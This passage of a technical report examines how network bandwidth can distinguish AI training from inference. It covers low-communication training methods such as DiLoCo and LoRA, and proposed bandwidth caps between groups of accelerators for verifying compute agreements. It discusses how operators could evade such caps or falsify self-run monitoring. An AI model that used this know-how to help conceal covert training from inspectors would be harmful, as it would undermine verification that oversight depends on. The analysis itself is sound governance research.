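Google's older TPUs show that chips with a modest scale-out connection can still be used for training. The sixth generation, Trillium or TPU v6e, has four 200 Gb/s NICs for every eight chips, according to Google Cloud. That is 100 Gb/s per chip, the same as the nominal front-end bandwidth per GPU in NVIDIA's B300 design. Google offers the chip for both training and inference, and connects 256 of them in a torus to form a pod.

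Ironwood probably has about the same scale-out bandwidth. Gupta and Mugazambi say TPU 8t has up to four times as much as Ironwood, the previous generation, so 400 Gb/s for TPU 8t implies about 100 Gb/s for Ironwood. Google sells Ironwood for large-scale training as well as inference. A rule that classified any cluster with 400 Gb/s or more per accelerator as a training cluster would have misclassified NVIDIA's 2-8-9-400 servers at an inference site and missed a pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips used for training.

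For NVIDIA's first four designs, the last column of the table gives the largest cluster, which is the full-bandwidth domain only if the network is non-blocking. A dash means the vendor descriptions discussed here give no figure.

| Accelerator and design | Uses the vendor names | NICs, including front-end | Scale-out bandwidth per accelerator | Full-bandwidth domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL or L40S (NVIDIA 2-4-3-200) | Graphics, inference, training of small models, fine-tuning | 3 for 4 GPUs | 200 Gb/s | Up to 128 |
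| H200 NVL or RTX PRO 6000 (NVIDIA 2-8-5-200) | Inference, training, fine-tuning | 5 for 8 GPUs | 200 Gb/s | Up to 256 |
| H100, H200 or B200 (NVIDIA 2-8-9-400) | Inference, training, fine-tuning | 9 for 8 GPUs | 400 Gb/s | Up to 256 |
| B300 (NVIDIA 2-8-9-800) | Inference, training, fine-tuning, scientific computing | 9 for 8 GPUs | 800 Gb/s | Up to 1,024 |
| GB300 NVL72 | Inference and training | 5 for 4 GPUs | 800 Gb/s | 144 to 576 |
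| Google Trillium | Training and inference | 4 for 8 chips | 100 Gb/s | – (pod of 256) |
| Google Ironwood | Large-scale training, inference | – | About 100 Gb/s, from Google's ratio | – (pod of 9,216) |
| Google TPU 8t | Pre-training | – | 400 Gb/s | Over 134,000 (pod of 9,600) |
| Google TPU 8i | Serving, post-training | – | Not published | Not published (pod of up to 1,152) |

The chips in a Google pod communicate over scale-up links, so the pod sizes do not measure the same thing as the full-bandwidth domain of NVIDIA's NICs. TPU 8t has 48 times as much scale-up bandwidth as scale-out bandwidth, according to the published figures.

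### Inference that stays on the front-end network

Part of the industry still associates training with the back-end network and inference with the front-end network. *Inference Requirements*, part of a design guide from the network maker Juniper, links training to heavy traffic between GPUs on the back-end network. Inference commonly consists of requests and responses that pass between users' applications, load balancers and servers, so Juniper concentrates on the front-end network, which has to deliver requests with predictable delay and keep working when a link fails.

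Juniper assumes that an inference service may grow by adding servers, with an optional load balancer to divide requests among them. This works without a back-end network if every server holds a complete copy of the model. A company running a model of about 100 billion weights for its own staff could operate this way. DeepSeek could not, because its decode servers send each other an estimated 150 Gb/s per GPU.

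These accounts are compatible because they describe operators of different sizes. Juniper's description may apply to many more sites than DeepSeek's, though perhaps to fewer accelerators.

An inspector therefore learns more from finding no back-end network at a GPU site than from finding one. Its absence makes ordinary training across many servers unlikely, although such training might still be possible over the front-end ports on a GB300 rack. A back-end network with one fast NIC per GPU could mean that the site is used for training or large-scale inference, or only that the owner bought the standard design.

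### One fleet for both uses

Some operators build one network for both training and inference. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, describes such a network in *5 Lessons from Building a Multi-plane Network Fabric for Agentic AI*. Its back-end network connects GPUs in more than 50 data centers and carries training, ordinary inference and the traffic of AI agents. CoreWeave says it never oversubscribes any layer of this network. On NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, the successors to GB300, each GPU has up to 1,600 Gb/s of back-end bandwidth.

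CoreWeave argues for a non-blocking network because agents share it with training, which reverses the usual reasoning. It says that training alone could tolerate some oversubscription, because its traffic is regular and engineers can plan for it. An agent may call a search tool, then a model, then another agent, and it waits for each answer before continuing. The delays add up, so a burst of training traffic that briefly fills a link can hold up a whole chain of small requests.

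This is marketing for CoreWeave's network, and the company gives no measurements of the effect of oversubscription. In Yoon and Yu's simulations, however, a 3:1 oversubscribed network with good routing met nearly as many deadlines as a non-blocking one. But they simulated only inference, while CoreWeave's argument depends on training and inference sharing the links, so it would not justify a non-blocking network at a site that only serves models.

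CoreWeave can afford to build non-blocking networks at this scale partly because of better switches. In a two-layer non-blocking network of switches with *k* ports, each leaf connects *k*/2 accelerators and uses its other *k*/2 ports for links to different spines. A spine has one port for each leaf, so there can be *k* leaves. The network can therefore join *k* × *k*/2 accelerators:

largest two-layer non-blocking network = *k*² ÷ 2

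CoreWeave uses a 102.4 Tb/s switch, enough for 64 ports of 1,600 Gb/s. Two layers of these switches could join 2,048 GPUs. Splitting each GPU's connection eight ways, as in OpenAI and Microsoft's design, gives each switch 512 ports and lets two layers join 131,072 GPUs, 64 times as many. This matches CoreWeave's statement that its design reaches 128,000 GPUs, 64 times the reach of a single network, although CoreWeave does not say how many parallel networks it uses.

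Google's Virgo connects a similar number of chips, about 134,000, in two layers. This suggests that switch technology limits the number of chips more than the needs of a particular training run do.

Other large operators say less about whether they share hardware between training and serving. Meta describes the network as critical for both, which could mean that it runs one shared fleet or separate clusters of similar design. OpenAI and Microsoft published measurements from a training job on 75,000 GPUs, but these don't show whether they also serve models on that network.

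Cloud companies also have reason to build for both uses because their customers decide what to run. Vahdat and Lohmeyer say that Google will offer Virgo with Vera Rubin racks as well as TPUs, connecting up to 80,000 GPUs in one data center and up to 960,000 across several sites. They name Thinking Machines Lab as a customer that both trains and serves models on Google's NVIDIA-based systems. The network may stay the same when one customer stops training and another starts serving on the same GPUs. To tell which customer is using it, an inspector would need the cloud company's rental and scheduling records, or measurements taken while the jobs run.

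## Training that needs little back-end network

An inspector can also make the opposite mistake, taking a cluster that helps train a model for an inference site because its network is modest. Developers can let groups of accelerators train separately for long periods and exchange results rarely. They can also improve a finished model with methods that consist largely of inference or that change very few of its weights.

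### DiLoCo's inner and outer steps

*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that exchanging gradients at every step assumes fast links in a fixed layout, identical accelerators and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method for groups of accelerators with poor connections between them. Each group has its own replica and its own share of the training text. One round has five stages:

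1. All groups start from the same weights.
2. Each group trains its replica alone for *H* inner steps, using an ordinary optimizer.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result is its outer gradient, with one number per weight.
4. The groups average their outer gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the starting weights. This is the outer step.
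5. Every group copies the updated weights and begins the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses momentum, so it also moves the weight partly in the direction of earlier rounds. Simple averaging performed poorly in the 2023 experiments.

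An outer gradient has as many entries as an ordinary one, so each exchange moves as much data as before, but only once every *H* steps:

average traffic per accelerator = 2 × *P* × *b* ÷ (*N* × *H* × step time)

In the earlier example, with 671 billion weights, 72 accelerators per replica and 10-second steps, each accelerator sent 37 gigabytes per step, or 30 Gb/s on average. With *H* = 500, it sends 37 gigabytes every 5,000 seconds, and the average falls to 0.06 Gb/s. The rack of 72 needs 4.3 Gb/s in total, while NVIDIA's B300 design gives each accelerator a nominal 100 Gb/s on the front-end network.

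The total for a group does not depend on the group's size. Ten racks that train together in the ordinary way still produce one outer gradient, so the average per accelerator falls by another factor of ten.

In DiLoCo's original form, the accelerators wait during each exchange. With 1 Gb/s per accelerator, sending 37 gigabytes takes five minutes, and the accelerators are idle 6% of the time. With 0.1 Gb/s it takes 50 minutes, and the idle share rises to 37%.

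The 2023 experiments used models of 60 to 400 million weights. With eight groups and a model of 150 million weights, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But results from models this small are weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

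### Streaming and asynchronous versions

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes to reduce the bursts. The groups exchange a few layers at a time instead of the whole model, keep training while the data travels, and send each number of the outer gradient in 4 bits.

In a test of Streaming DiLoCo, two groups of accelerators trained a model of one billion weights and exchanged each part of it every 100 steps. They sent 1/400 as much data as in ordinary training. After 250 billion tokens, both methods had a loss of 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two of three benchmarks and two percentage points lower on the third. Douillard and colleagues estimate that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gb/s link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training.

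In a simulation of a model with 100 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo kept the accelerators computing 95% of the time with a link of 1 to 5 Gb/s between groups, while ordinary training needed 300 Gb/s. The simulation leaves out limits on bandwidth inside each group, and the largest model actually trained in the study had four billion weights.

In Google's next version, groups no longer need to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program, run on CPUs, that collects parts of the model from whichever groups are ready, performs the outer step and sends the results back. Each group copies its weights to the memory of its own CPUs and sends them from there over the data-center network, so this traffic does not need a back-end NIC on every accelerator.

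The loss in quality was again small. A model of five billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens by eight groups, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Google found similar results for models with up to nine billion weights.

Google chose this design mainly for reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without the failed chips. Operators with excellent networks may therefore adopt low-communication training too, in which case the links between groups would carry little traffic during a very large run. According to ZDNet Korea's *구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다*, Google has already used the method to train a model of 12 billion weights across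 four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s.

### Runs over the internet

The largest well-documented training run over ordinary internet connections produced a model with 72 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, and a validator scored each contribution before the other participants used it.

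Each round had 30 inner steps, which took 20 minutes, and an exchange, which took 70 seconds. The participants shortened the exchange by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries in the outer gradient. Each entry sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per weight, 1/146 of what sending every entry as a 4-byte number would take. They stored what they didn't send and added it to the next round's outer gradient.

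By this arithmetic, each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round and downloaded up to 37 gigabytes from the other 19. Downloading that much in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gb/s. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 Mb/s per node, which would fit this rate only if it applied to each of the eight GPUs separately. Averaged over the round, the download is only about 0.03 Gb/s per GPU. This average would grow with the number of participants, because everyone downloads every contribution instead of a finished sum.

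The table shows the scores Lidin and colleagues measured for this model and four others. ARC-Challenge has science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the best continuation of a text, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Trained over | Weights | Tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
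| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is roughly level with the two models trained in clusters, although Llama 2 70B was trained on almost twice as many tokens. The training data differed, so the effect of the slow links can't be isolated from the table, but the results make a large loss of quality unlikely. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, but the figures come from the first run of a continuing project, which used a different method.

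Training Covenant-72B took little computation by the standards of leading developers. At the speed estimated earlier for Llama 3 405B, Meta's 16,384 GPUs could have done the arithmetic in less than a day. For comparison, *Agora* cites a 54-day period of Meta's run.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest decentralized run. It says it trained a model of 107 billion weights over 1 Gb/s connections in July 2025. It made this claim in a press release when it had only begun a public retraining, and it promised to publish the weights and benchmarks once the retraining finished. The claim therefore rests mainly on the company's own account.

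### Each group normally needs a whole replica

DiLoCo reduces traffic between replicas but not within them. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each replica trains on accelerators in one place with fast links among them. Together, those accelerators need enough memory for the whole replica and its optimizer state, about 16 bytes per weight.

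Eight GPUs with 185 gigabytes each could hold about 90 billion weights on this basis, before leaving room for activations. Covenant-72B, which needs about 1.15 terabytes, was already near the limit for one server. A rack of 72 such GPUs could hold about 830 billion weights, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would take two racks.

DiLoCo also stores the shared starting weights and the outer optimizer's momentum, which add 8 bytes per weight. Most of this can stay in CPU memory. For a model of 100 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo adds only 20 gigabytes to the 1,117 gigabytes that the accelerators hold for the weights and the inner optimizer.

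Some developers have found ways around the limit. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a public run that used pipeline parallelism to split a model of 7.5 billion weights among participants. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a model of two billion weights on 16 separate 48-gigabyte GPUs, using a method for MoE models that lowers the memory each GPU needs.

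Splitting a larger model this way takes more bandwidth than DiLoCo but much less than operators install. Two 72-GPU racks could each hold half of DeepSeek-V3's layers. In DeepSeek's training run, each GPU processed about 1,540 tokens per second, so 144 GPUs would process about 222,000. Each token's activations take about 14 kilobytes, so the racks would send each other about 25 Gb/s in each direction, or 0.35 Gb/s per GPU. Faster GPUs would need proportionally more bandwidth.

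The number of groups may be a harder constraint than memory. Meta's 16,384 GPUs would fill about 228 racks, but the larger experiments described here used at most 20 groups. In the 2023 experiments, adding groups beyond eight brought diminishing returns, and Douillard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research was most needed on how to scale the number of groups efficiently. A run of Meta's size split into 16 groups would need about 1,000 accelerators per group. The accelerators within each group would exchange ordinary gradients at every step, so they would need either a scale-out network or a scale-up domain as large as one of Google's pods.

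A site without any scale-out network is therefore unlikely to match a leading training run by itself. But a site with a network that connects only a thousand accelerators could be one group in such a run, linked to the other groups by ordinary long-distance connections.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to many tasks, and training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, and only the weight updates require gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) warn in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that reinforcement learning may not show the usual difference in traffic between training and inference.

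DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of how GPU time divides between generation and training. Each GPU generated 1,850 tokens per second in production and processed 1,540 per second in training. If a developer trains once on every generated token, generation takes about 45% of the GPU time. If the developer discards half the answers, generation takes about 60%. Long answers would raise that share further, because decode slows as the KV cache grows. The estimate leaves out the time for scoring answers and running tools.

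In a synchronous system, the accelerators generate a batch of answers, update the weights and then generate the next batch. Accelerators that finish short answers early may have to wait for the longest ones. An asynchronous system avoids this wait by having one set of accelerators generate answers continuously while another set updates the weights and regularly sends out a new version. Some answers then come from slightly outdated weights, so the developer has to limit how outdated the weights can be or correct for the difference.

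The new weights account for most of the traffic between the two sets. For DeepSeek-V3, they take 671 gigabytes at 1 byte each. At 67 tokens per second, an answer of 20,000 tokens takes five minutes, so five minutes is a plausible interval between versions of the weights. Sending them that often requires 18 Gb/s for each generating replica, or 0.25 Gb/s per accelerator if the replica fills a rack of 72. The answers travel the other way and need less than 0.01 Gb/s for the whole rack, even at 8 bytes per token.

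A site that only generates answers for reinforcement learning could have the same network as a site that serves users, because its accelerators would also be running inference. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to find out where the answers go and how often new weights arrive. The accelerators that update the weights still exchange gradients, but they may be fewer than half of the total and could be in another building.

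### Fine-tuning a small set of added weights

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, the developer adds the product of two thin matrices, one of size *m* × *r* and one of size *r* × *n*, where *r* is a small number such as 16. This reduces the number of trained weights from *m* × *n* to *r* × (*m* + *n*).

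Covenant-72B's width is 8,192, so each of its square attention matrices has 67 million weights. LoRA with *r* = 16 trains 262,144 weights instead, 256 times fewer. Applying LoRA to all four attention matrices in each of the 80 layers gives 66 million trained weights, or 0.09% of the model.

Replicas exchange gradients only for the trained weights, so at 2 bytes per weight the gradients take up 131 megabytes instead of 144 gigabytes. With eight accelerators per replica and a 10-second step, average traffic falls from 29 Gb/s per accelerator to 0.03 Gb/s, even though the replicas still synchronize at every step. Adding LoRA to the model's other large matrices would make this traffic a few times larger. In reinforcement learning with LoRA, the developer would likewise have to send only the added weights to the generating accelerators.

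LoRA also reduces memory use because the unchanged weights need no gradients or optimizer state. The 72-billion-weight model takes 144 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, plus about one gigabyte for the added weights, their gradients and their optimizer state. It could fit on a single 185-gigabyte GPU with some room for activations. The only traffic between accelerators would then be the small gradients of the added weights.

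Many LoRA runs are short enough to do on one server, which needs no back-end network. In MLPerf Training 6.0, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA lists a LoRA run for Llama 2 70B that took 0.4 minutes on 512 GPUs, or 3.4 GPU-hours. At the same efficiency, one server with eight GPUs would take about 26 minutes.

### Which gains each method has delivered

Low-communication training can produce a general-purpose model from scratch. In controlled comparisons of models with up to nine billion weights, it reduced quality little or not at all. Covenant-72B, also trained this way, is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. None of these runs shows that the method works as well for a model with hundreds of billions of weights and many trillions of training tokens.

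Reinforcement learning and LoRA normally start from an already trained model. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which is much better at reasoning, but DeepSeek had a fast network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether reinforcement learning under a bandwidth limit could bring significant gains, and whether developers could use LoRA for pre-training. LoRA's low network needs are much less in doubt for fine-tuning. An agreement that restricted only large pre-training runs would leave both methods available for improving existing models.

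Leading developers still use large synchronized runs for pre-training. NVIDIA's partners used 8,192 GPUs together for their largest MLPerf entries, and OpenAI and Microsoft have reported a job on 75,000. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes how Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing fast links between data centers for clusters too large for one site. This investment suggests the companies do not expect low-communication methods to replace fast networks soon. Douillard and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary data parallelism may owe its dominance more to years of tuning for existing hardware than to any inherent advantage.

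## Limiting bandwidth between groups of accelerators to rule out training

A fast back-end network can serve training or inference, so some researchers propose limiting the network instead of trying to infer its use from its bandwidth. The owner of a site would divide its accelerators into groups, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to everything outside. Each group could serve a model by itself, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train one together by ordinary methods.

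A cap on bandwidth between groups limits only the traffic that leaves a group, so the group keeps its fast internal links. US rules have used bandwidth in other ways. Export rules led to the H800's slower NVLink, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used bandwidth to decide who had to report to the government. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order covered cloud companies' clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 Gb/s of networking, until another order revoked it in January 2025.

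### From the Fixed Set to retrofitted limits

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the Fixed Set, a small group of chips with fast links to each other and very little bandwidth to other chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described such limits as more targeted than restricting all access to AI chips, but warned that they could also affect other workloads.

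*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the Fixed Set with an adjustable cap. In a Fixed Set, each chip accepts connections only from the others in its set. A secure component checks for added chips or altered firmware and disables the chips if it finds either. With an adjustable cap, each chip has a cryptographic identity, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips it may connect to. Chips and network parts in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner of a Fixed Set needs a way to replace them without letting extra chips join. An adjustable cap avoids this problem but needs a secure way to change the limit remotely.

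Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to the networking equipment, so owners could add it to accelerators already in use. They propose a physical switch that gives each group of accelerators either a very slow outside connection or a normal one of about 400 Gb/s. Inspectors and security cameras would confirm the switch's position and check for other connections, and a metal enclosure could block radio signals. They estimated in 2024 that this system would take less than two years to develop.

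The parties to an agreement can easily change a limit on bandwidth between groups of accelerators if they later agree to allow more training. A government that leaves the agreement can remove the limit just as easily, whereas a limit built into the chips would last longer.

### The gap between gradients and tokens

A cap on bandwidth between groups of accelerators can prevent training while still allowing inference, because copies of a model exchange gradients the size of the model during training but only receive requests and send answers during inference.

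Scher and Thiergart compared the bandwidth needed to train and to serve Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100 GPUs, the size of one replica in Meta's training run. At 2 bytes per weight, the gradients take about 810 gigabytes. If each group sends its gradients to a central server and receives the average back every 6.2 seconds, it needs 131 GB/s in each direction. When the same group serves the model, it reads about 40,000 tokens per second. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and the group needs only 85 kilobytes per second (kB/s). Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving the model.

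The cap has to be far below 131 GB/s because low-communication training needs much less bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart assume that the groups exchange gradients a hundredth as often and compress them a hundredfold, which lowers the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). They suggest a cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 kB/s, in each direction. That leaves enough bandwidth for the tokens and would make even this form of training about 100 times slower. They offer the figure only as an illustration, since multiplying the two reductions is a rough guess.

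They also consider pipeline parallelism, in which groups pass activations to each other. In Llama 3.1 405B, a token's activations take about 33 kilobytes, roughly 15,000 times as much as the 17 bits that identify the token. For a model with activations less than a third as large, a 1 Mb/s link would carry 12.5 tokens per second. With hundredfold compression, the rate would still be about 2,000 times lower than in Meta's training run.

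This calculation's estimate of the bandwidth needed for inference already looks too low. Scher and Thiergart took their inference speed from a test in which 16 GPUs processed 5,000 input tokens per second. In DeepSeek's production service, a prefill server with eight GPUs receives 73,700 tokens per second, including cache hits. At 17 bits per token, that takes 1.25 Mb/s, so one server would exceed the cap meant for 128 accelerators. Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could compress text to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, 16 such servers, with 128 GPUs in total, would still need about 1.2 Mb/s.

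A higher cap would solve this problem but weaken the restriction on training. At 20 Mb/s, the compressed, infrequent exchange that Scher and Thiergart considered would need about 5 times the link's bandwidth instead of 100 times.

### A prototype on four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published measurements from a small prototype. It had two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, connected by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each server counted the data sent and received, and a central database collected the counts every 15 seconds.

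| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training with exchanges at every step | Llama 3.1 8B; a Mixtral MoE model with 3.7 billion weights | 2–3 GB/s |
| Text inference | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, and less than for images |
| Training with DiLoCo | Llama 3.1 8B | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s |

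Images caused more traffic than video because a short video takes so much computation that the servers finish videos less often than images. Traffic from all three kinds of inference stayed below 1 MB/s once the model was in memory, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin set their software to raise an alert when traffic exceeds that rate. They write that a hard limit at the same rate would keep the ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

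In the DiLoCo test, each server trained alone for 500 steps between exchanges. This reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still produced bursts far above 1 MB/s, which the software detected.

A hard limit would have slowed this run without stopping it. At a limit of 1 MB/s, the DiLoCo run would have needed about 28 hours to send its 100 gigabytes, while the ordinary run, with no limit, could move its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half at 2 GB/s. By this rough comparison, the DiLoCo run would have taken about 20 times as long. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used only a basic version of DiLoCo, so their test is weak evidence about versions that also compress the exchange.

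The prototype shows that two separate replicas exchange very little data when they serve text, but it does not test the kinds of serving that use the network most. The models were small, the text model ran on a single server, no experts were spread across servers, and the tests did not include KV caching. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify the measurements, because the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines.

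They also estimate the traffic of a production system. If each of 72 GPUs serves DeepSeek-R1 at 10,000 tokens per second, and each token takes 2 bytes, the group needs 1.4 MB/s, which is more than the limit that worked in the prototype. Their protocol lets an operator negotiate a higher limit by showing that its service needs one.

Other engineers are working on better enforcement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a 2026 prototype by Amodo that uses programmable network cards to limit each server tray's bandwidth. Anthropic already limits bandwidth to make its model weights harder to steal.

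### A design for racks of 72 GPUs

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a looser cap for larger groups. Each group is one GB200 rack with 72 GPUs. A device at the rack's boundary limits traffic, averaged over a minute, to 1 Gb/s in each direction, or about 14 Mb/s per GPU.

The company based the cap on the bandwidth a rack would need to serve a model with six trillion weights at full speed. The rack could read about 450,000 tokens per second, which comes to 5–6 MB/s with protocol overhead. Requests with many images could raise this to 30–60 MB/s. The cap of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) is just over twice the highest estimate.

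The design also includes a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen group. Groups can't contact each other directly, so an operator trying to train across them would struggle to send data to the right one.

Lucid Computing estimates how much these measures would slow secret training of a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times as many as the model the groups serve. Even at 8 bytes per weight, half the usual amount, training this model takes 480 terabytes of memory. The GPUs in a rack have 13.5 terabytes in total, so one replica would fill 36 racks. The slow links would then connect parts of the same replica, where DiLoCo does not help.

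The effect of the cap on a 36-rack pipeline follows from three steps:

1. Each token crosses 35 boundaries in the forward pass and 35 in the backward pass. At about 33 kilobytes per crossing, that adds up to 2.3 megabytes per token.
2. Thirty-six links of 125 MB/s can carry this traffic for about 2,000 tokens per second.
3. Without the cap, the same racks could train on about 432,000 tokens per second, so the cap alone slows training by about 220 times.

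Random routing increases the slowdown because most of the data would arrive at the wrong group. The company calculates a slowdown of at least 350 times under several assumptions that favor the trainer, such as fourfold compression of activations and use of the racks' CPU memory. Its central estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 times.

These figures are much weaker evidence than measurements. The company that produced them is developing the system they support, and it used an AI research tool, Anthropic's Claude, to produce them. It has not yet built the system or had anyone try to defeat it. Readers can repeat the pipeline arithmetic from the stated inputs, but the overall estimate also depends on the random routing and would be well below 350 if the routing failed.

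The estimate applies only to models much larger than those the groups serve. In the earlier DiLoCo example, a rack training a model with 671 billion weights exchanged an average of 4.3 Gb/s with the other racks. Lucid Computing's cap would slow that exchange only about fourfold, though the router would also make training harder. The company says its design is not meant to prevent a group from training models that fit within it, or from doing fine-tuning or reinforcement learning internally.

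All of these proposals could fail because of undeclared connections, altered equipment or better training methods. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an opponent might need to compromise only a few devices, whereas some other mechanisms fail only if the opponent compromises every chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects limits on group size and bandwidth to lose value quickly as distributed training improves, and recommends them only alongside mechanisms that track total computation. Lucid Computing presents its cap as a first stage before network taps, which let inspectors check the content of traffic as well as its volume. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe such a design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

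### What the caps would change in modern serving

The comparison between gradients and tokens assumes that only requests and answers leave a group. An operator who runs prefill in one group and decode in another also has to send KV caches between them. The table compares the three caps with the average of 5.2 Gb/s per GPU calculated earlier from DeepSeek's figures.

| Proposal | Accelerators per group | Cap on the group | Cap per accelerator | KV traffic as a multiple of the cap |
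|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 1 Mb/s | 0.008 Mb/s | About 670,000 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 8 Mb/s (1 MB/s) | 4 Mb/s | 1,300 |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 1 Gb/s | 14 Mb/s | About 370 |

Expert traffic would exceed the caps by even more. DeepSeek's decode GPUs send an estimated 150 Gb/s each, about 11,000 times the loosest cap in the table. Prefill, decode and all the experts of a replica must therefore be in the same group.

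The conflict remains even with smaller KV caches. Moonshot AI's proposal for prefill in a separate data center uses a hybrid model chosen for its small cache, but it still needs an average of 0.4 Gb/s per prefill GPU, almost 30 times Lucid Computing's cap. A cap high enough to allow this kind of serving would also allow more low-communication training.

DeepSeek's 176-GPU serving unit would not fit into a group of 72 or 128 accelerators. On servers with eight GPUs, even a smaller deployment would need fast NICs and switches inside the group.

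Groups the size of a GB200 rack, like Lucid Computing's, avoid this problem for most current models. But separating prefill from decode inside a rack normally requires a copy of the weights for each. The company's example model has six trillion weights at 1 byte each, so two copies take 12 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes and leave little room for users' KV caches. The operator would probably have to run both phases on the same GPUs or let the phases share one set of experts, as *ExpertPlex* proposes. Two copies of a one-terabyte model would fit easily.

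Random routing would burden some services more than the cap would. It would usually send a conversation's next turn to a group that does not hold the conversation's KV cache. Fetching the cache from another group would take too long (about three minutes at 1 Gb/s for the 22-gigabyte cache in the earlier coding example), so the new group would have to process the whole conversation again.

Cache hits made up about 56% of DeepSeek's input, so losing all of them would more than double the tokens its prefill servers compute. The median turn in the earlier coding trace is almost entirely history, so the tokens computed for it would increase about 60-fold. These are upper limits, because each group could keep its own cache of common text, such as the instructions a service puts before each conversation. Lucid Computing acknowledges that random routing would probably affect performance and calls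 for more research. Scher and Thiergart's proposal has no random router, so an operator could keep each conversation in one group.

### Loading models and other costs

Before a group can serve a model, the operator has to load the weights. At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest switching each group to full bandwidth occasionally, for example every 48 hours. At Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s, a model of six terabytes would take about 13 hours to load. That may be acceptable for a model that stays in service for weeks, but not for one that the operator updates daily.

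Any exception for loading weights has to be narrow, because a connection fast enough to load weights is also fast enough to exchange gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending new weights through a server that the inspectors trust, where they can check the data before it enters the group. Loading also moves data mainly in one direction, while training moves it in both, so separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic could help.

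Operators who generate images would need higher limits than those who serve text. Image traffic in the prototype peaked at more than five times Scher and Thiergart's cap for a group of 128 GPUs. Scher and Thiergart suggest reserving certain groups for image generation and monitoring them more closely, but they acknowledge that an agreement might have to block image generation.

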